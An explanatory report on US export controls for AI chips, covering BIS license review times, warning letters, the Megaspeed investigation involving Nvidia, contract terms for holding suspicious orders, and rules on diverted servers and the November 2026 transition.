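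BIS can also return an application without action if gaps in it prevent a decision and BIS can't get them corrected. The seller can't treat a return as permission, and if it files again, the 90 days start over. Returns seem to be much more common than denials. In fiscal year 2023, BIS approved 85 percent of applications, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026), and denied 2 percent, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). It presumably returned most of the other 13 percent.

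If BIS returns an application because the sale needs no license, it has to include a statement that no license is required. This is useful to a seller that applied out of caution, but the statement doesn't cover a sale through a reseller if the application left the reseller out.

If BIS intends to deny the application, it must first notify the seller in writing. The letter gives the legal basis, the specific reasons as far as national security allows, and any changes that would lead BIS to reconsider. The seller has 20 days to respond. The denial becomes final 45 days after the letter unless BIS tells the seller within that time that the decision has changed. The seller then has another 45 days to appeal.

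The list of possible changes may be the most useful part of the process. If BIS writes that it would reconsider the sale if the reseller were removed, the server maker can take that specific request to the cloud company. BIS can pause the time limit while the two companies negotiate.

### How long BIS takes now

BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its annual report. That is within the 90-day limit, but companies that sell advanced technology report much longer waits.

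*Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 US technology exporters between January and March 2026, about two-thirds of them semiconductor companies. Fifty-six percent said reviews took more than 180 days on average, and only 22 percent reported averages within the legal limit. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026) found that some applications had been pending for one to two years.

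The official average and the surveys can both be right. BIS's figure covers applications it has processed, so one that has been pending for a year doesn't raise the average until BIS closes it. The figure also includes every kind of controlled product, and many are much less contentious than AI chips. The surveys are biased the other way. CSIS recruited its respondents through trade associations with an interest in faster licensing, and it acknowledges that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer.

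Sources also disagree about when the slowdown began. A letter to BIS that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July compares the 62 days in 2025 with 38 days in 2023 and blames BIS's current leadership. But BIS gives an average of 60 days for 2024, so if that is correct, almost all of the rise in the official average came before the current administration took office. Difficult cases may still have slowed since then. In the US-China Business Council survey, 56 percent of companies said that licenses comparable to their pending ones used to take one to three months.

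The delays have several possible causes. Current and former BIS employees told NPR anonymously that Jeffrey Kessler, the agency's head, personally screens every application out of fear of making the wrong decision, according to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026). The Commerce Department has defended its practice, saying that BIS will no longer "rubber-stamp" applications that raise grave security questions. Several companies told CSIS that applications for certain countries, mainly China, seemed to be waiting at the final approval stage for policy guidance from BIS's leaders. If so, a seller can't assume that a license is close once the other departments have finished their reviews.

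For the Malaysian order, the best available guide is probably the median wait of 135 days reported by the seven companies in the CSIS survey that didn't list China as a primary market. The 20 companies that did list China reported a median of 210 days. These samples are too small to give precise figures, but a seller should plan for a wait of four to seven months. The wait could grow, because the November 2026 rule sends applications for five more countries to the same reviewers.

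If the recipient is on the Entity List, a seller is very unlikely to get a license to send it AI chips. BIS granted only 16 new licenses for listed companies in the last three quarters of 2025, and those were for unusual situations such as closing down operations in countries under sanctions.

These delays also matter to data center operators that need a license to keep serving restricted companies. Their transition period is 90 days, the same time BIS has to resolve an application or refer it to the President. An operator that applied on 19 November 2026 could receive its answer on the last day of that period even if BIS met every deadline. If the application took 135 days, the operator would have to stop the service for about six weeks or continue without a license.

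### Licensing in the United Kingdom

Exporters elsewhere may get faster answers. In the first quarter of 2026, the United Kingdom closed 66 percent of standard individual license applications in its newer processing system within 20 working days and 92 percent within 60 working days (about 12 weeks, slightly less than the US limit), according to the UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026). These percentages cover many kinds of goods and, like the US average, leave out applications still open, so they don't show how long the UK would take over a large order of AI chips. But they are consistent with the CSIS survey, in which companies familiar with foreign systems said most allied countries finished within 60 days.

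A seller of Nvidia servers can't take advantage of this by shipping from London, because it would still need the US license and might also need a British one. Similarly, neither a BIS license nor Malaysia's permit for high-performance US chips can replace the other.

### Why silence and encouragement are not permission

If the server maker hears nothing from BIS for several months, the rules don't support concluding that BIS has no objection. They require BIS to resolve an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, but they don't say that the seller may ship if BIS misses the deadline. They treat silence as a lack of objection only for the departments advising BIS. Silence from BIS itself can mean refusal, because a proposed denial becomes final after 45 days if BIS sends no further notice.

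Encouragement from officials is more tempting to rely on, especially when the officials are senior. In July 2025, Nvidia said the US government had assured it that it would get licenses to sell its H20 chip in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials confirmed that the sales would go ahead. About two and a half weeks later, Malay Mail reported that, according to sources, BIS had not issued any licenses, although billions of dollars' worth of orders depended on them.

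Nvidia could reasonably have used the assurance to plan production or keep customers informed. But if it had shipped, it would have had no license number, approved quantity or list of permitted recipients. Officials can also change their minds, or may have been describing a policy that still needed conditions. The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore operator on Nvidia's no-sell list, also involves a disputed claim of permission.

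If an official encourages a sale, the seller should ask for the license or a written statement that the sale doesn't need one. It should hold the order until that document arrives, then check that the document covers the order. A license for 50 servers doesn't cover 100, even if someone at a meeting described the whole project as approved.

### Reporting a possible violation

A voluntary self-disclosure concerns past conduct. Suppose the server maker shipped ten servers to the same cloud company last year and now learns that a forbidden user received them. It can report this to BIS, whose *Enforcement* page presents disclosure as a way to reduce penalties. But the disclosure doesn't authorize the new order for a hundred servers. The server maker still has to hold that order and apply for a license if it wants to proceed.

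The disclosure also carries risks. National Law Review's *BIS Investigations* lists self-disclosures among the common triggers of investigations and warns that everything a company hands over becomes evidence. BIS may find further violations when it examines several years of transactions. Many violations carry strict liability, so BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving intent to break the rules. The seller should get legal advice before it files, and it shouldn't use a disclosure as a general request for guidance.

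Staying silent is also risky, because BIS can learn about the same shipment from a bank, a freight forwarder, a whistleblower or an allied government. The seller would then have lost the chance to come forward first, and might have made things worse by continuing to supply the buyer.

### Letters that BIS sends to sellers

Sometimes BIS contacts the seller first. Hogan Lovells' *BIS issues guidance on addressing diversion risk* summarizes guidance from July 2024 on four kinds of message:

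- A supplier-list letter names a foreign party that isn't on a public restricted list but has exported to, or helped others deal with, destinations or users of concern. The seller should look closely for red flags before filling an order from that party. It may receive the letter even if it has never dealt with the party.
- A Project Guardian request asks the seller to watch for a particular buyer or for inquiries about a particular product. If one appears, the seller should deny the order, or at least suspend it, and contact its local BIS enforcement agent.
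- A red flag letter warns that an existing customer may have illegally passed on the same type of product that the seller previously supplied. The seller has to investigate before it deals with the customer again.
- An is-informed letter imposes a license requirement. Shipping without that license is a violation, just as it would be under a published rule.

Of these BIS notices, only the is-informed letter creates a new license requirement. After any of the others, the usual steps for red flags apply. If the seller ships without resolving the red flags, BIS treats that as an aggravating factor, especially when the warning came from a red flag letter or a Project Guardian request.

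Such a letter also makes it much harder for the seller to claim that it didn't know. If BIS has written that a customer probably diverted the last shipment, the seller can no longer plausibly argue that it had no reason to suspect that customer. Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls ‘Loopholes’ Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* notes that BIS emphasized the "high probability" standard of knowledge in the July 2024 guidance and applied it the following month in a $5.8 million settlement with a US company.

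These letters go to individual companies, so there is little public evidence of how BIS has used them since 2024. The 455 "warning letters" that BIS reported for fiscal year 2025 are a separate tool for closing enforcement cases. BIS clearly still has the power to inform companies directly. According to the National Law Review, § 744.24 includes this power for goods that present an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to, a data center covered by the section. After such a notice, the seller needs a license even if it believes the buyer is honest.

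A seller shouldn't treat silence from BIS as a good sign. BIS may not know about the buyer, or it may have written only to a competitor. A sales employee may also have received a letter and not passed it on. The company should therefore have one address for letters from BIS and add the parties named in them to its screening system the same day.

### Reasons to ask and reasons to hesitate

The best reason to apply for a license is that BIS may know something the seller can't find out. It might have intelligence about the reseller's owners, or know that the reseller has approached four other server makers. If BIS denies the license, the seller will have avoided the sale, though it may never learn what BIS knew because a denial letter can leave out sensitive reasons.

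A license also gives the seller legal certainty, but only for what the seller disclosed. That certainty has become more valuable as penalties have risen. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026) reports that BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, while indictments rose from 112 to 162. Indictments are probably a better guide to an ordinary exporter's risk, because one company, Cadence Design Systems, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties.

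Delay is the most obvious reason to hesitate before asking the licensing authority. Fifty-four percent of the companies in the CSIS survey said they had lost business because of slow licensing, and some had stopped pursuing certain opportunities. But if the law requires a license, the seller can only wait or give up the sale. Delay matters more in deciding whether to ask when the seller could resolve the doubt itself, such as by persuading the cloud company to replace the reseller with tenants it can identify.

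Sellers also worry about revealing their business. BIS keeps license information from the public unless the Commerce Secretary or the head of BIS approves its release. An August 2025 law requires that two congressional committees receive an annual report naming applicants and recipients. Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025) describes concern that a leak could damage a company's reputation. But the annual report covers only recipients that are in an arms-embargoed country and also on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, so it wouldn't include the Malaysian order.

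Sellers' fear that asking will start an investigation is harder to dismiss, because BIS both issues licenses and investigates violations. An application that mentions earlier shipments to the same buyer may lead an official to ask about those too. Still, a seller with nothing to hide is unlikely to be a priority. According to Mondaq, Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that investigators already had more cases and leads than they could handle. The administration has asked for 370 more enforcement positions, so this may change.

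Sellers gain very little by not asking the licensing authority, though some might prefer this because a written request proves that they had a concern. If a seller has followed a proper hold procedure, its own files already record the concern, and an investigator can request them. A seller that destroys such records or avoids creating them risks looking as if it chose not to know about the problem.

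Asking the licensing authority has probably also become harder. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), a November analysis for CSIS, finds that the Commerce Department is emphasizing export control enforcement while engaging less with industry. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that government training and outreach have slowed. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) links the decline in public engagement partly to staff turnover and a long government shutdown. Malay Mail's sources say that soon after taking office, Kessler told staff to limit contact with companies.

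Only 8 percent of companies in the CSIS survey described BIS as "very responsive". The Office of Exporter Services did answer 4,755 more telephone and email inquiries in fiscal year 2025 than the year before, but that fiscal year began under the previous administration, and the count doesn't measure how helpful the answers were. Companies may also have asked more often because they couldn't get information in other ways.

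The lack of contact is likely to hurt small sellers most. Several companies told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application. A small distributor may not be able to afford that, but it can send a complete application, which gives BIS fewer reasons to stop the clock or return it. It can also write the expected wait into the sales contract. For the Malaysian order, the contract might let either side withdraw without penalty if there is no license after seven months.

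## The Megaspeed case: a sales stop and a disputed permission

Megaspeed International is a Singapore data center operator that was one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia, according to NDTV Profit. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, while US officials were investigating whether it had diverted AI chips to China. A Malaysian subsidiary reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips for another eight months, and Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department permitted this. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, a chronology updated on 1 December 2026, finds no public charges or court filings.

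The most reliable source is a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, which the Department of Justice (2026) posted on 17 November 2026. The departments said they do not usually comment on open investigations but were doing so to correct inaccurate reporting. Most other details come from The New York Times, which relied heavily on unnamed officials.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
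| 2024 | Commerce opens an inquiry into Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singapore officers inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang | Joint statement |
| June 2025 to about February 2026 | The Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, receives large shipments of Nvidia chips | Press report |
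| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel contacts the investigators | Press report, citing unnamed officials |
| August 2025 | Alice Huang leaves Megaspeed | Megaspeed |
| Later in 2025 | The Justice Department takes over the case | Joint statement for the transfer, press reports for the date |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS puts Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List | Published rule |

### What the two departments confirmed

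Commerce opened its inquiry after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. Its request to Nvidia covered "direct or indirect sales". Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) advises distributors and resellers to prepare for similar requests, since investigators may find their transactions in a supplier's records before contacting them.

The departments didn't explain why Nvidia stopped selling. They said the sales stop and the inspection happened in the same month but didn't give exact days, so Nvidia may have been reacting to the records request, to the inspection or to concerns of its own. They also didn't identify the chips, the quantities or the rules that Megaspeed may have broken. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* mentions an October 2025 investigation claiming that Megaspeed helped move about $2 billion worth of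 Nvidia chips into China, a figure that doesn't appear in the joint statement.

The departments reported that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), from the partisan outlet RedState, points out that the departments identified none of the 17 as a Megaspeed defendant. According to NDTV Profit, Semafor reported in mid-November that there was no indication at the time that the Justice Department would seek criminal charges against Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

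The departments confirmed only that Justice took the lead on the case after the inspection. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a more awkward account from the Times. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined to meet Teter and forwarded his emails to Kessler. According to a Commerce official, Kessler told them to keep handling the case strictly according to the rules. Some officials still thought the contact could taint the case, and the Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

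The two accounts are compatible because the departments did not say when or why the transfer happened. NDTV Profit reports that the Times found no evidence that Nvidia had succeeded in influencing the outcome.

### The reported shipments to Speedmatrix

Tom's Hardware, citing the Times, reports that Speedmatrix kept receiving chips after June 2025. The shipments are believed to have included Nvidia's H200s and newer Blackwell chips, and came either directly from Nvidia or through third parties. According to RedState, Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, also says Megaspeed kept buying chips after the sales stop.

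Accounts differ on what happened to the chips. Tom's Hardware reports that they were handed off to China. *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist* cites a Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia hardware for Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, in a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian group YTL. According to that report, the chips stayed in Malaysia and Alibaba used them remotely. The two accounts could both be true if they refer to different chips.

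Sending the chips to China without a license would have been a violation at any point in those eight months, but whether renting them to Alibaba was also a violation depends on whether BIS's disputed reading of its older controls is correct. YTL calls the allegations speculative and unsubstantiated.

Malaysia's trade ministry and customs department are investigating whether chips imported for or through Speedmatrix later left the country. Malaysia introduced permits for US AI chips in July 2025, so any lawful departure after that date should be on record. The ministry also says it never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix to operate in Malaysia.

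Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. Its current chief executive, James Tan Yong Pong, says the company has hired a US law firm to review its chip inventory. A complete inventory with serial numbers could show fairly quickly whether chips were diverted, particularly if someone independent of Megaspeed confirmed it, but it wouldn't show who had been using the chips.

### Who is said to have permitted what

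Press reports mention two permissions that are easy to confuse. Teter said Kessler gave permission to contact the investigators, and nothing in Stanciuc's account suggests that this extended to shipping chips. Tom's Hardware reports, in a single sentence, Nvidia's separate argument that Commerce gave Nvidia permission to ship the components to Megaspeed.

That leaves most of the important facts unknown:

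- **The official.** The report attributes the permission to the department and names nobody.
- **The form.** It could have been a license, a letter, an email or a remark in a meeting.
- **The recipient.** Nvidia's reported argument refers to Megaspeed, but the shipments reportedly went to Speedmatrix.
- **The goods.** There is no public list of chip models or quantities that the permission covered.
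- **The date.** A permission from before June 2025 would mean much less than one that Commerce gave after Nvidia had stopped selling.

The joint statement neither confirms nor denies that Commerce gave permission. The omission is notable because the statement was meant to correct inaccurate reporting, but the departments may have avoided discussing evidence in an open case.

A license would be the easiest form of permission to prove, but it seems the least likely, since BIS wasn't enforcing a license requirement for Malaysia at the time. An official could therefore have correctly told Nvidia that a sale to a Malaysian company didn't normally need a license, but that advice would not have covered a sale in which Nvidia knew the chips were going on to China.

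An official may also have heard about the shipments and not objected. Nvidia might cite that as evidence of good faith, though not as authorization.

The argument would also make it harder for Nvidia to claim that server makers or distributors had supplied Speedmatrix without its knowledge, because a company that had permission for a shipment presumably knew about it. Both claims could still be true if Nvidia asked about some sales and others went through intermediaries.

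If Nvidia does have written permission, the Commerce Department will also have to explain why it allowed sales to a group that its own agents had inspected or that was already under investigation.

### The dispute over blacklisting

For more than a year after the inspection, Nvidia's own sales stop was the main publicly known barrier to Megaspeed getting more chips. BIS could have bound every supplier by putting Megaspeed on the Entity List. It could also have sent is-informed letters to Nvidia and the server makers, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

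Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months. He held Commerce responsible, saying it "has the pen". In a letter of 15 November, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused Commerce of delaying restrictions despite repeated national security warnings, according to MeriTalk. President Trump backed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick but, according to Public Trust Tracker, also said of him, "He might have delayed it."

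An interagency committee decides by majority vote which companies to add to the list (Federal Register, 2024). Commerce chairs it, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury (Federal Register, 2025). If Bessent's four agencies all had seats, they could have outvoted Commerce. Either the committee didn't vote or Commerce didn't act on the result, and nobody has said publicly which. Bessent's remark about the pen suggests that Commerce could control the timing because BIS drafts and publishes the listings.

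A general pause in new listings may be a less suspicious explanation for part of the delay. Commerce added no companies to the list between October 2025 and 23 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), and it also held off on listing DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and CXMT, a Chinese memory chip maker. But the pause doesn't explain why Commerce didn't act between June and October 2025. A wish to keep the investigation secret doesn't explain it either, because agents had already interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive.

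Relations between the departments may have been poor more generally. According to MeriTalk, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule on remote access. BIS would normally write such a rule itself.

Singapore asked the US for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker. RedState reports that Singaporean authorities held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while they tried to trace server shipments.

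### What the listing covers

BIS listed Megaspeed because of a "significant risk" that it would be or become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule does not state that a diversion occurred. A listing needs much less evidence than a conviction, so this one doesn't settle the criminal case or the dispute over the earlier shipments.

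All seven companies now need a license for anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume it should deny their applications. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that goods already in transit may arrive under the earlier terms within 30 days of the rule's release.

McGuire has questioned how far the listing reaches. It lacks the footnote that extends some Entity List restrictions to foreign-made goods containing US technology, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. That would be a serious gap if no other rule applied, because Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan. BIS rejects this reading and says exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made. BIS seems to be right about advanced AI chips, because the foreign direct product rule already covers them worldwide.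 The missing footnote could still matter for less powerful foreign-made hardware.

Some of the other listed companies dispute their listing. MSFusion, a Malaysian company, says it has no equity relationship with Megaspeed. Alibaba owns Apex Enterprise Solutions, which buys computing capacity for Alibaba in Southeast Asia, and calls the subsidiary's listing "erroneous", according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*.

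### What other sellers should ask about their own holds

McGuire has asked whether Nvidia's "no sell" listing applied to Speedmatrix and to another company in the group, PT Megaspeed International. The answer isn't public. *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry describes Speedmatrix as a wholly owned subsidiary of Megaspeed International. An ordinary ownership check should therefore have connected the two.

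A search for the name "Megaspeed" would have found only three of the seven companies that BIS later listed, missing Speedmatrix, Swiftdata, MSFusion and Apex. An ownership search would have found Speedmatrix but probably not Apex or, if MSFusion's account is accurate, MSFusion. To find companies like Apex and MSFusion, a seller has to look at who pays, where the servers go and who uses them.

Searching by country can also be unreliable. BIS lists PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but the Malaysian ministry counts only two of the seven as Malaysian, and "PT" is the usual prefix for Indonesian companies.

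Intermediaries are harder to control. If Nvidia stopped only its own sales, a server maker could have kept supplying Speedmatrix without breaking any instruction from Nvidia. Commerce's records request covered both direct and indirect sales, and a seller that may have to account for both should also stop both. Tom's Hardware noticed in November 2026 that Nvidia still listed Megaspeed as a cloud partner, which could easily have led a distributor to think the company was an acceptable customer.

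Nvidia may never have applied the sales stop to Speedmatrix, it may have made an exception, or someone may have bypassed Nvidia. Each would need a different remedy, and probably only Nvidia's records could show which happened.

Someone with a close relationship to a customer's executive shouldn't be able to release that customer's orders. Nvidia has set up a board committee on national security and export controls, but the committee can prevent this only if the company tells it about exceptions before the goods ship.

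If Nvidia had written permission naming Speedmatrix, the chips and the quantity, it could settle much of the present dispute by producing it. A seller should also keep a copy of what it told the official, because permission to supply "Megaspeed's Malaysian data center" means little if the official didn't know that a Chinese company would use the servers.

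## Changing or cancelling an order, and chips already delivered

A sales stop like the one Nvidia placed on Megaspeed prevents a buyer from getting more chips but does not affect the chips it already has. A seller is therefore better off looking for a safer version of the order before the servers leave its warehouse.

### Changes that can remove a risk

A change helps only if it removes the fact that caused the doubt. Most changes settle one doubt and leave another.

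| Change | Doubt it can settle | Doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Another end user | Who will use the chips | Whether the new user is a stand-in for the old one |
| Another site | Where the servers will run | Who will rent them |
| A less capable chip | Whether a restricted company could get more computing power than § 744.24 allows | Diversion, and the older "for an entity" control if the chip is still a controlled one |
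| Direct delivery, without a distributor | Who holds the servers on the way | What the operator does after they arrive |
| Direct contracts with tenants, without a reseller of computing time | Who the tenants are | Whether a tenant is working for someone else |
| Installation under a trusted operator | Whether the servers go into the racks and stay there | Who uses them remotely |

Suppose the US-owned Malaysian cloud company, which refused to identify its Singapore reseller's customers, offers to drop the reseller and rent the hundred servers to two Malaysian banks. This could resolve the question of who will use the servers, because the seller can contact the banks itself. The seller should still ask what happened to the reseller, which had booked every server and gave them all up within a day. The reseller may be planning to use them through the banks' accounts.

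Switching to a less capable chip has much the same effect as reducing the order. If each chip had half the H100's processing performance, the new data center couldn't exceed the threshold in § 744.24, but the older control could still apply.

Having the chips installed under a trusted operator is probably the most useful change to an order for preventing smuggling, especially if the seller's own technicians install them and record the serial numbers. If the operator is a US company, this change may also remove the license requirement for Malaysia. That exemption depends on who the ultimate consignee or end user is, so a locally owned buyer that only rents floor space from a US company may not qualify. WilmerHale notes that § 744.24 has no exception for data centers that US companies operate.

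BIS's *Part 764*, the enforcement part of the EAR, prohibits any transaction or other action intended to evade the rules, including a change to an order. Renaming the end user to get past a reviewer would be a clear example. If the seller has already described the order to BIS, it must report any material change in writing as soon as it learns of the change, because the EAR treat earlier statements as continuing in effect.

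### Contract terms that make a hold possible

Export law may prohibit a seller from shipping chips, but the contract has to settle what the seller owes the buyer for not delivering them.

The most important contract term is a compliance condition, under which the seller has no duty to deliver until the buyer has supplied specified information and the seller has any license it needs. Without this condition, a buyer that pays on time can say it has done everything it promised. In the US, the Uniform Commercial Code, which almost every state has adopted for sales of goods, lets a party with reasonable grounds to doubt the other's performance demand assurances and suspend its own performance while it waits. But the doubt has to concern something the other party owes, and a buyer may not have to answer questions about its tenants unless the contract requires it.

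A suspension right lets the seller pause deliveries without breaching the contract's delivery dates. Morrison Foerster recommends pairing it with a duty to cooperate with end-use checks. Katten suggests that data center contracts prohibit use by restricted companies and resale to them, and include rights to audit, suspend and terminate. If the manufacturer sells through a distributor, the distributor's contract with the operator needs the same terms. Otherwise, the manufacturer will have rights only against the distributor, which no longer has the servers.

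Refund terms should specify when the seller returns a prepayment, whether it may deduct costs, and that the money goes back to the account that paid. A request to refund a different company in another country is itself a warning sign.

Audit rights need to survive termination. Otherwise a seller that cancels the last three tranches may lose its right to inspect the first.

A force majeure clause excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents performance, and a well-drafted one covers a license denial or a new export rule. It is much less likely to cover a seller's own unresolved suspicion, because no government has forbidden the shipment and another company might have judged the evidence differently. The clause may also fail if the event was foreseeable. Anyone who signs a contract to supply Thailand after 19 November 2026 knows about the license requirement and should make the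 license a condition of delivery.

The sequence below is based on assumed terms for the Malaysian order: a price of $30 million, 30 percent paid in advance, delivery on day 60, and a penalty of 0.5 percent of the price for each week of delay.

| Day | Contract without compliance terms | Contract with them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The buyer pays $9 million. | The buyer pays $9 million and agrees to identify every reseller and tenant before delivery. |
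| 40 | The seller discovers the reseller and holds the order. The buyer replies that its customers are confidential. | The seller suspends the order, which moves the delivery date. The buyer has 30 days to answer. |
| 60 | The delivery date passes, and the penalty starts at $150,000 a week. | Nothing is due. |
| 70 | The buyer still hasn't answered, and has no duty to. | The buyer hasn't answered, so the seller terminates and refunds the $9 million. |
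| 75 | The buyer demands the servers, or its money back plus damages. | The seller can offer the servers to someone else. |
| 90 | A sales director proposes shipping half the order to calm things down. | |

If the seller in the middle column had applied to BIS on day 45 and waited 135 days, the median in the CSIS survey for companies outside the China trade, the penalties would have reached about $2.6 million. A court might excuse a seller that could prove the sale was illegal, but this seller has only a refusal to answer and a strong suspicion, and its lawyers will have to explain to a judge why that was enough. The proposal on day 90 is the greater danger, because shipping any of the servers could turn a contract dispute into an export violation.

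Katten advises lenders to expand their default triggers to cover export controls. This would give an operator with a large loan a reason to keep its tenant records in order even after the seller has been paid in full.

### What General Prohibition 10 covers

Once chips have gone to a forbidden place or user, the seller's main legal problem is General Prohibition 10 in BIS's *Part 736*. A company may not sell, buy, finance, store, use, transport, forward or "otherwise service" an item subject to the EAR if it knows that a violation involving the item has occurred, is about to occur or is intended. Part 764 repeats the prohibition and extends it to negotiations over such dealings.

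The prohibition still applies to a chip after it has been smuggled. For example, a repair shop in Bangkok that took no part in smuggling a server breaks the rule if it repairs the server knowing it was smuggled. The rule also covers non-US companies, and no license exception applies.

The prohibition applies only if the company has knowledge of a violation connected with the item in question. A data center that uses its servers for something unexpected but lawful doesn't trigger it. If an owner smuggles one server, the prohibition doesn't automatically cover everything else that owner has bought.

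Remote access makes this harder to apply. If an operator starts renting a Chinese company more computing capacity than the threshold allows without authorization, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, so a violation can occur without anyone moving the chips. The seller's engineers may then have to stop maintaining the servers.

### A buyer that diverted the first tranche

In the earlier example, the US-owned operator in Thailand ordered 8,000 H100s in four tranches. After the first delivery, an inspector finds 75 of the 250 servers missing. A week later, the seller's support desk receives a repair request from Shenzhen with the serial number of one of the missing servers. The operator has no explanation, and nobody had a license to send the servers to China.

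The seller has to stop delivering the remaining 6,000 chips to this operator. Torres Law (2020), in a handbook on disclosures, stresses that a company that has identified specific potential violations must prevent similar ones, if necessary with "stop-ship" orders. The seller can sell the undelivered chips to another customer, but it can't send them to this operator while it is aware of a high probability that they will end up where the earlier ones did. If the second tranche is already on its way, the seller should have the carrier turn it around.

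**Repairs.** The seller must refuse the repair request from Shenzhen, because even accepting the server under warranty would mean transporting, storing and servicing it. According to BIS's list of red flags, a company asked to service or upgrade a controlled item must first resolve any uncertainty about whether the item ever had the license it needed. The support desk therefore needs access to shipping records. It should also keep the request, which is the best evidence of where the servers went.

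**Software support.** Firmware updates and paid support for a known diverted server probably count as servicing it, and the seller can block both by serial number. A driver that anyone can download is a harder case, because the seller usually doesn't know which chip will run it. The prohibition doesn't mention software updates, so a seller that wants to keep providing software or support for the diverted servers should ask BIS first.

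If the original export was lawful, the prohibition may not yet cover the 1,400 chips still in Thailand. But the operator's behavior suggests that it may intend to move them too, and knowledge of an intended violation is enough for the prohibition to apply. The operator may also have lied about the whole tranche from the start, in which case the violation could extend to all 2,000 chips. The seller should suspend support until it knows more.

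**Payments.** Suppose the operator still owes half the price of the first tranche and has prepaid for the second. The prohibition covers financing, so the seller shouldn't extend the operator's credit on the diverted servers or agree to a new payment plan. The text is less clear on whether the seller may collect the existing debt for those servers, so it should ask BIS before accepting payment. Refunding the prepayment looks safer because those chips never shipped, but the seller still needs to check the recipient against sanctions lists.

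The rules make it easiest to return diverted chips to the United States. Once an unlawful export has been disclosed, Part 764 requires only a notification to the director of BIS's Office of Export Enforcement for the item's return. BIS's web page *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, however, says only that the office will presumptively recommend authorizing such returns. The regulation should prevail, but a careful seller can ask for written confirmation. Sending the servers from Shenzhen back to the rack in Thailand is a new reexport and may need its own authorization.

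For anything else, the seller needs permission in advance. Its request has to list the specific activities planned, such as storing 75 servers in a Hong Kong warehouse until a ship is available. BIS accepts these requests from any company that knows of a violation, even if the company didn't commit it. Permission covers only future dealings and doesn't excuse the original violation.

If the seller did its checks and had no reason to suspect the operator, it may not have violated anything, and it can report the diversion without filing a disclosure about itself. Self-disclosure becomes relevant if the seller's own conduct is in doubt, for example because it ignored a red flag before the first shipment or its engineers repaired one of the servers after the inspector's report. The seller then has to file quickly, because BIS gives credit only if the disclosure arrives before the government has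 learned substantially the same information elsewhere and opened an inquiry.

Reporting someone else's violation is generally voluntary under Part 764. But this seller relied on the exemption for US-owned recipients, so it will have filed a monthly report naming the destination and the end users. Statements to BIS are treated as continuing in effect, so the seller probably has to correct that report now that it knows some of the servers are in Shenzhen. Torres Law also warns that a disclosure itself creates knowledge of the violations, so a seller that reports the diversion and then ships a spare part can't claim it didn't know about it.

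### The November 2026 transition rules

The rule on remote access and new license destinations changed the status of many orders already under way. It has two transition periods, one for goods and one for data centers.

The 30-day clause covers shipments that lost their license-free treatment. They may proceed if they were en route on 19 November 2026 and completed within 30 days, which means by 19 December. Suppose a locally owned operator in Thailand had three tranches outstanding on the day the rule took effect:

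- The first was on an aircraft and arrived two days later. It needs no license.
- The second was on a ship due on 22 December. It was en route in time but will arrive too late, so the seller needs a license or a new destination before the ship docks.
- The third was in the seller's warehouse, packed and paid for. It needs a license, and neither the date of the contract nor the payment changes that.

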